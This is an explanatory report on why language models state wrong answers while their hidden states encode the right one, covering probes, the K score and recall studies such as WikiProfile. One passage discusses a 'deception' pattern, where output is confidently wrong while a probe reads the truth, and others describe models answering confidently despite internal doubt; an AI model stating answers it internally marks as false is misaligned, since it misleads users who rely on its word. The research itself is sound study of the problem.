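# Why language models fail to use facts they internally encode

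## What it means for a model to encode a fact and not say it

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, calculating from the text so far which piece is likely to come next. Such models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, often because the training text lacked the fact or the model never learned it. But in some cases, a measurement of the model's internal numbers, taken while it produces the false answer, indicates the true one.

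*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. When asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a language model gave a high probability to "yes", though Sting is a musician who sang in the band The Police. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations rated "no" as more likely. So the model contained information that distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, but its output did not reflect it.

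### From text to a chosen token

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the lists then pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones. The list that a model holds at one layer for one token is its hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because a layer does not replace the list but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule as a sum, which in words is:

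hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between tokens, for instance from "Sting" to the end of the question. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's hidden state separately and often retrieves facts. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information from one layer can remain there through the later layers even if none of them uses it.

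After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a selection rule picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the token with the highest probability, but most systems pick at random, favoring tokens with higher probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

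For a yes-or-no question under greedy decoding, the model's answer depends on the margin, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its strongest rival. If "yes" has a logit of 7.2 and "no" has 6.0, the margin is 1.2 and the model answers "yes". If those were the only two possible tokens, "yes" would have a probability of e^1.2 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 77%. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that this reduces the whole final hidden state to a single number, the margin, and then to that number's sign. Both steps can lose information about the right answer, and neither can add any. A hidden state can therefore hold good evidence for "no" while the margin favours "yes".

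### Reading hidden states and changing them

The classifier in the Sting case is a probe. To build one, researchers run a model on many questions with candidate answers, record the hidden states, label each answer as correct or incorrect, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden states. They then test it on questions not used in the fitting. Liu and colleagues used one of the simplest designs, a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's final hidden state. They converted its scores for the candidate answers into probabilities to compare the probe's confidence with the model's.

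A probe that works shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. It does not show that the model uses it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a probe can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output. They would treat its success as a hypothesis, which an experiment on the model's internals then has to confirm. (Whether such probes read truth at all, or something that merely tends to accompany it, is a separate dispute.)

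A feature is a direction in a model's hidden states that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "this is a person's name". The further a hidden state extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for features than for probes, because changing a feature must also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They add that the direction someone finds may be only one of several ways the model represents that concept.

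A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one function. To find circuits, researchers typically run a model on two contrasting sets of inputs, copy one part's internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. Circuits matter here because the parts that produce an answer may not be the parts that encode whether it is correct.

Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it runs, usually by adding a feature's direction to them, to test or alter its behaviour. A common way to find the direction is to average the hidden states over texts that show a concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) does this for 334 concepts, with 48 texts of each kind per concept. If adding a "this is doubtful" direction made a model hedge, that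 would be evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, which a probe alone cannot provide.

### Where a reward enters

In pretraining, a model works through trillions of tokens of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its millions or billions of internal settings) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually followed. The result is a base model. Nothing at this stage rewards helpfulness or truth as such, and the model is trained to predict the false sentences in the text just as it is the true ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says that a base model continues a user's text rather than answering it.

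Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of instructions and good responses, still by predicting the next token. Next, in the classic method Barolo describes, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, developers can also reward outcomes that a program has checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this method alongside human feedback.

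These rewards are based on the model's output. Villuri and colleagues note that preference training does not directly supervise the hidden states, which users never see. This training could therefore change a model's answers while leaving the evidence in its hidden states largely unchanged.

Rewarding confident answers during post-training may widen the gap between what an assistant model encodes and what it says, but it cannot be the only cause. Liu and colleagues measured mismatches in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older base models that had no post-training.

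### An unexpressed answer and an unexpressed doubt

When a model encodes a fact but does not state it, people say that it "knows more than it says". The phrase covers two situations that are worth distinguishing.

In the first, the unexpressed answer, the model's internals favour the correct answer while it outputs a wrong one. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a probe on its hidden states might score "Canberra" above "Sydney" even though the model writes "Sydney". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) built a formal definition around cases like this. It found that internal scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than any score taken from the output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average.

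In the other situation, unexpressed doubt, the model's internal states indicate that an answer is wrong or unknown, but the model states it confidently anyway. For example, a user might ask what year Marta Obrecht, a chemist who never existed, moved to Leiden. The hidden states carry a signal typical of unfamiliar names, but the model writes "1931" with no hedge. There is no correct year for the model to encode, so the best output would have been an abstention, such as "I don't know".

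Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, studied a related case. They gave models a passage and a question that the passage could not answer. The models usually answered anyway, yet a linear classifier trained on their hidden states, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples, could distinguish the two kinds of question. On one benchmark, adding a hint to the prompt that the question might have no answer raised one model's score for identifying unanswerable questions from 5.7 to 85.6 out of 100.

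Both problems persist in newer models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports unexpressed answers in eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, though its questions depended on evidence in the prompt, not on stored facts. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a model's stated confidence as little more than a check on whether the output looks plausible, while an intermediate hidden state clearly signals that the calculation used corrupted input.

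An explanation of one gap need not explain the other. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, that would explain why the model did not hedge about Marta Obrecht, but not why it answered "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", since both answers sound equally sure. If the question fails to bring out a stored fact, that would explain "Sydney", but not why the model did not admit to being unsure. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between errors where a model lacks the answer and errors it makes despite having it. Unexpressed doubt can accompany either kind of error, while an unexpressed answer is possible only when the model has the answer.

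Yes-or-no questions, such as the one in the Sting case, blur the distinction because a signal that "yes" is wrong is also a signal that "no" is right. When a question asks for a year or a city, a signal that one candidate is wrong doesn't show which of the others is right.

Researchers also use "know" in different senses. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates encoding (having a fact stored in the weights) from recall (producing it when asked), and tests both by behaviour. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it in at least one context resembling the original text, and as known only if the model usually answers each of four differently framed questions correctly. Villuri and colleagues say a model "knows" what a linear classifier can predict from its hidden states. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.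 Philosophers tend to require more. One of the five definitions in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), for example, requires a true belief that belongs to a wider system of beliefs. From here on, this report says a model "knows" a fact if a probe can read it out of the model or a prompt can elicit it, without claiming that the model believes it.

### Three ways for a probe and an output to disagree

Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements between the probe and the output into three kinds, based on how confident each was. In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept the quotation marks because the word labels a pattern of probabilities. The Sting case can look like a lie, and some earlier researchers had used that vocabulary, but Liu and colleagues saw no sign that these models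 represent someone else's mind, as people do when they deceive. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output does better on others, so the probe is more accurate overall if it does better on more of them.

The probe was more accurate than GPT-J's output on three sets of questions, each with two possible answers. The probe scored 62.5% and the output 61.8% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), 88.6% and 84.1% on SciQ (science exam questions), and 71.0% and 50.4% on CREAK (true and false claims from crowdworkers).

 

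The calibration of the two differed as well, that is, how well confidence matched the actual rate of being right. The probe was well calibrated on all three sets, and the output only on SciQ, and there only reasonably so. Much of the probe's advantage came from this. It often "won" a disagreement by leaning slightly towards the right answer where the output was sure of the wrong one, which looks more like an unexpressed doubt than an unexpressed answer. (A probe may also be unsure simply because it reads little from the hidden states.)

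Confident contradictions, the "deception" pattern, were common only on CREAK, where the output was no more accurate than chance and the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format per experiment and thought a better one would likely change the CREAK results substantially. The cases that most resemble lying may therefore be a result of the prompt format.

One test for heterogeneity took a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the output's, with the weight chosen on 500 separate examples. The mixture beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, and on SciQ it raised GPT-J's score from 88.6% to 90.5%. Mixing in the output should not help if the output is only a degraded copy of what the probe reads, so each evidently draws on something the other misses.

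Part of the probe's lead may come from training, since the probe learns from many labelled examples and the model answers without that training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of question, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

They concluded that most mismatches in these models reflect different prediction pathways, not a hidden intent to produce false output. The evidence supports that for two small base models and one kind of probe, and they allowed that later models might behave in more complicated ways. But "different pathways" is more a description than an explanation, because it leaves open which pathways are involved and why they diverge.

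### The explanations on offer

Two of the proposed explanations apply mainly to answers the model encodes but doesn't express. One is that the weights store the fact, but the question fails to retrieve it. The other is that the right answer reaches the logits, but the model outputs a different one.

The remaining explanations mainly concern doubts that a model encodes but doesn't express. Three involve training: fiction in the training text teaches models to make things up, grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" teaches them to guess, and human raters reward answers that sound sure. Two involve the model's internal structure: the circuit that recognises a name may be separate from the one that recalls facts about it, or the check on an answer may run in the wrong place or be blocked.

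## How researchers measure the gap between internal knowledge and answers

The measured size of the gap depends on what researchers compare. The easiest comparison needs no access to hidden states, because a model can grade its own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score, P(True). The score separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models and when they first showed the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

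They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. A predictor trained on trivia had some success in picking out the arithmetic and programming questions that the model could answer, though its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues saw a possible flaw: the predictor might learn which questions are hard in general, and not what this particular model knows. (*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by checking whether another model's hidden states predict the errors just as well.)

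A probe can make the same kind of prediction from hidden states. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B, measured before the model produced any of its answer. Predictions based on question length and the popularity of the subject were little better than chance, with AUCs of at most 0.58 and 0.60. But the task was fairly easy, because the "unknown" questions were ones the model got wrong in all eight attempts, and the test left out those it sometimes got right. This kind of signal can reveal doubt that the model doesn't express, but it can't reveal an unexpressed answer because there is no answer yet to score.

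### Reading truth from hidden states

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in hidden states without telling the classifier which statements were true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and recorded the model's hidden state for each. From every "yes" state they subtracted the average "yes" state, and likewise for "no", so that the classifier could not simply detect the word. They then fitted a linear classifier that gave each statement a probability of being true, choosing the weights that made this sum as small as possible:

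(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term of the formula penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula includes no information about which statements are true, so the method assumes that few features of a text other than truth behave so consistently under negation.

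Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this classifier was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their bias towards one label, and a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the classifier's accuracy on its hidden states did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This result looks most like a model encoding a correct answer that it does not give, but it rests on a single model because most of the others were not misled.

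In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote or collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to classify the sentences from a language model's hidden states, using five topics for training and testing it on the sixth, which it had not seen in training. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. When they gave one of the language models a few labelled examples and asked it whether a sentence was true, its accuracy was about 54%.

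Azaria and Mitchell suggested that one reason a model may write a sentence its own hidden states mark as false is that it generates text one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, since Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way. GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, though Pluto is one of the two largest. Most of the sentences in the main experiment came from tables of facts rather than from the models, so the accuracy figures mainly show that hidden states can be used to distinguish true sentences from false ones in text the model reads.

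Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested answers that four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had written freely on ten datasets. Earlier probes usually read the hidden state at the end of the question or the end of the answer. Their main finding was that the signal is strongest at the token that makes the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics problems. The best scores from the output logits were 0.75 and 0.71 on the same two sets. The probe's advantage over the logits was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, where the probe scored 0.83 and the logits 0.79.

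These detectors transferred poorly to other datasets. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, which had earlier encouraged talk of a universal "truth" signal. But little of this transfer remained when Orgad and colleagues subtracted what the logits alone could achieve. The exception was transfer between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness.

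They then used the probe to choose answers, sampling 30 for each question and picking the one it rated most likely to be right. This changed accuracy little on questions the model already mostly got right. For some kinds of error, including questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Separate probes, which predicted the kind of error from the hidden states, did worst on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67 across the four models).

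### K, a score for each question

Researchers usually calculate AUC over a whole dataset, so a probe can score well just by rating answers to easy questions above answers to hard ones. Such a probe would predict errors but couldn't tell which of two answers to the same question is right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore based their definition of knowledge on comparisons between answers to the same question.

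Take a question, a set of plausible answers, and some method of scoring each answer. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. Then

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the scoring method gets every pair right and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a scoring method that uses its internal calculations gives a higher average K than any method that uses only its output probabilities, and the difference is larger than chance variation would explain.

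Suppose researchers ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives Sydney a probability of 0.62, Melbourne 0.17, Brisbane 0.08, Canberra 0.06 and Perth 0.02. Canberra scores higher than one of the four wrong answers, so K, the fraction of wrong answers ranked below the correct one, is 0.25. If a probe scores Canberra above all four, K = 1 for the probe, and the difference is evidence that the model encodes an answer it doesn't express.

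Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three external scores. The first is the answer's probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two tokens at 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.2. Every extra token lowers this product, so the second score corrects for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. In this example, that is √0.2, or about 0.45. For the third score, P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and asked it to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".

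A case from Gemma 2 9B shows how far the scores can diverge. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
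| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, while the model's most likely output by far is "BMW". But the probe gives every candidate, including both right ones, less than a 50% chance of being correct. K measures only ranking, so a perfect K does not mean that the hidden states "confidently" favour the truth.

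### What *Inside-Out* tested

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered four relations: who someone married, which company makes a product, which record label represents an artist, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. Capital cities would be easier to guess because there are only about 200. They asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each.

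For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared each answer with the one in the database, and a manual check of 1,080 of its judgments found it more than 99% accurate. For 64% of the questions, the database answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could answer. Each question was paired with one right answer, the model's greedy output, and one wrong answer sampled from the same model. The questions were chosen this way so that right and wrong answers would both come from questions the model could answer. If the wrong answers had come only from questions it could not answer, the probe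 could have learned to detect whether the model had any knowledge of the subject. It would then have measured the model's uncertainty, which is of little use for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### A large gap in ranking, a small gain in answers

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead was 40% (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods or architecture might explain the variation between models, but they did not test this.

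P(True) was the best of the external scores everywhere, and Llama's small gap is due to it. Much of what Llama fails to produce is therefore not very deeply hidden, since anyone can get at it by proposing an answer and asking whether it is correct. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the study tried three, with prompts that nobody had optimised. A better one might narrow the gap further. (In logic problems, Villuri and colleagues found that a small model's logits already held most of what a probe could read.)

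For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the marriage questions averaged about 200 candidates each, and a probe that ranked at random would seldom put the right one first.

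Gekhman and colleagues also asked whether the probe could improve the answers themselves, by picking the best of the 1,000 samples.

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
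| A right answer whenever the samples contain one | 44.3% |

Choosing answers by probe score improved on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, or 2.5 percentage points. A further gain of about 40% was not achieved because the model never generated some correct answers that the probe would have chosen.

The last row of the table suggests the opposite. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked one for 23.7%, so it missed an available right answer for about a fifth of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues think that many of these right answers were lucky guesses, which would explain why the hidden states did not favour them. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe raised its accuracy by only one percentage point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. This can happen because scoring a right answer above most of the wrong ones can raise K considerably, but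 the probe picks only the answer it scores highest.

### Economic statistics and rare facts

Most questions in *Inside-Out* have a single right answer. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) studied numerical estimates, which can be closer to or further from the true value. They gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number each model wrote with a linear model's prediction from the hidden state at the last word. To keep the linear model from copying values from neighbouring counties, they tested it on US states that were absent from its training data.

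The comparison used rank correlation with the official figures, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. With Llama 3 8B, the linear model scored 0.71 for the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, while the text answers scored 0.41. For the number of businesses per 100,000 people, the scores were 0.68 and 0.03. On familiar statistics, the text answers did as well or slightly better, scoring 0.90 against the linear model's 0.87 for population and 0.65 against its 0.63 for unemployment. The pattern was similar for firms and European regions, and in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. With only 50 labelled examples, the linear model did better than the text answers on nearly all the statistics.

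Longer reasoning did not close the gap. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per question, compared with 8 for its non-reasoning counterpart, but the linear model still beat both on most statistics.

Some of this is probably not stored fact. Buckmann and colleagues describe it as generalised knowledge, and note that the exact figure may never have appeared in the training text. The hidden state for a county might encode only that it is poor and rural, and the linear model would then learn from the labelled examples that such counties have more overdue mortgages. In an experiment that partly addresses this concern, Buckmann and colleagues trained a small network with the true figures for other statistics, but only the language model's own rough written estimates for the statistic in question. The network beat those written estimates by an average of 7.2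 percentage points. Training on the other statistics alone usually did worse than the written estimates.

Testing directly for stored facts requires knowing what the model read in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, and asked multiple-choice questions about things whose names appeared exactly once in that text. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option 54% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, while a probe for correctness scored 84%. The 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly 68% of the time, and the probe still scored 84%. The smaller gap suggests that larger models express more of what they encode, though Ye and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly, because picking one of four options and separating right from wrong are different tasks. The probe can even score lower than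 the model, as it did for frequently mentioned subjects, where the largest model's answers scored 92% and the probe 72%.

All these studies of hidden states used models whose internals outsiders can inspect. For the leading commercial models, outside researchers have to use a model's behaviour to infer which facts it encodes.

### Labels, and whether the model uses what a probe finds

*Inside-Out* trained its probe on 2,000 labelled questions but used none for the external scores. When Liu and colleagues gave a model's output similar training, it overtook the probe on two of their three sets of questions. *Inside-Out* has no such comparison. The labels may have taught the probe what right answers tend to look like, though not the test answers themselves, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts. The wrong answers in the training set were sampled at a temperature of 2, which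 makes improbable tokens much more common, so some may have been odd names. A probe that gave odd names lower scores would favour the real names in Wikidata. This cannot fully explain the results, because the probe also ranked "BMW", an ordinary name for a manufacturer, below "Volvo Buses".

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a general check on what a probe has learned by itself. Researchers train the probe on a control task that it can solve only by memorising its training examples. If it also does well on that task, its success on the real task may reflect the probe's own learning more than what the model encodes.

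Even a probe that passes may be detecting what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by splitting hidden states into features and removing some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output often changed the output, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. K does not distinguish between these two kinds of feature, so a high internal K cannot show that the model had usable knowledge and failed to use it.

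It is also harder to interpret the 9% of questions where the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never produced it. The probe read the hidden state after the model had processed a candidate answer, so it could rate "Volvo Buses" only after someone had supplied that answer. The model's hidden states may favour the right answer once it is supplied, yet contain nothing that would lead the model to it from the question alone. The probe measured recognition in these cases, but the failure may lie in recall, as when people cannot think of a name but recognise it when they hear it.

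## The view that the question fails to retrieve a stored fact

A language model computes its answer from the words of the question, using weights trained on other wordings of the fact, rather than looking the answer up in a table. If the question differs too much from the training text, it may fail to retrieve a fact that the weights encode. *From Storage to Access* (2026) argues that a model's top answer would then give only a lower bound on what the model encodes.

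Calderon and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They compare a missing fact to an empty shelf and an unreachable one to a lost key. They argue that most errors the best models now make about Wikipedia facts involve facts the models have stored but fail to retrieve.

### Testing storage and recall through behaviour

Calderon and colleagues tested this with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where the band played its first gig.

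Two tasks test whether a model encodes a fact. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words, and completes the sentence. The second uses the same passage but ends with a question, because models trained as assistants may continue a text in an unrelated way. The model must answer both without reasoning first, to make it less likely to infer the fact from others.

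Four tasks test recall without giving the model the passage. Two ask direct questions, where the answer comes after the thing asked about in the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"). The other two reverse that order ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). Each pair has one version close to the source's wording and one in everyday language. The remaining four of the ten tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

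The model answers each item eight times, and passes if more than half of the answers that can be marked right or wrong are right. One pass on an encoding task makes a fact encoded, and passes on all four recall questions make it known. This gives five profiles, which for the Oasis fact would look like this:

- Direct recall: the model completes the passage and answers all four questions immediately.
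- Recall with thinking: it completes the passage, but answers all four questions only after writing out some reasoning, perhaps about the band's early years in Manchester.
- Recall failure: it completes the passage, but misses at least one question even after reasoning. It might name the club when asked where Oasis first played, yet name the wrong band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk.
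- Encoding failure: it can't complete the passage and doesn't pass all four questions, with or without reasoning.
- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the passage but reasons its way to the answer, for instance from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there.

### Full shelves and lost keys

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models.

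| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

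GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts that they didn't encode.

From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Recall failures became more common partly because the larger models had stored many more facts that they could fail to recall. Of the facts it encoded, the smallest model recalled 6% directly and the largest 47%. These figures, from Calderon and colleagues, suggest that larger models are better at recalling what they store, although the researchers conclude that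 a larger model stores more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them.

The test for knowledge is also much stricter than the test for encoding. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each of the four recall questions, independently of the others, it would pass all four for only about 72% of the facts. A "recall failure" may therefore be a fact that the model can state in answer to some questions but not others. This still fits the view that the question fails to retrieve a stored fact, but the failure is milder than the term suggests.

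### Rare facts

If recall depends on how closely a question resembles the training text, it should be worse for facts that appeared in few contexts during training. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was worst, and narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

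*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) instead attributes errors on rare topics to a model's limited room, which forces it to compress what it learns. It tested recall of scholarly references, and the quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve, rising with the model's size and with how often the topic appeared in training. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. The two explanations may apply to different facts. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and developers probably give it priority in training, so a large model may have room for nearly all of it and still lack most of the academic literature. Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

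### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). A model with the reversal curse can answer what Barrington directed, but not who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

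*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to next-token prediction. A sentence that gives the director's name before the film's title trains a model to produce the title after the name, but not the name after the title. More text doesn't solve this, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

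In WikiProfile, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models encode the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

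However, a model can answer the multiple-choice question with a link in only one direction. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, and check whether the club matches the question. The result still shows that the model has some usable link between the two names, so the error isn't simply a missing fact.

Multiple-choice questions are also easier to guess. Ye and colleagues asked their three OLMo 2 models about events after the models' release, and kept only questions that none had ever answered correctly in open-ended form. The models still chose the right option 33 to 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

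### Why reasoning might help recall

Most of these questions need no chain of deductions, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. One explanation is that the model's own writing recreates a context like the one in which it learned the fact. A few sentences about Manchester clubs and the early 1990s resemble an article about Oasis more than a bare question does, so they may help the model recall the name.

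Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Reasoning raised the chance of a right answer in every model they tried, and questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones. The researchers then separated two possible causes for the improvement in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

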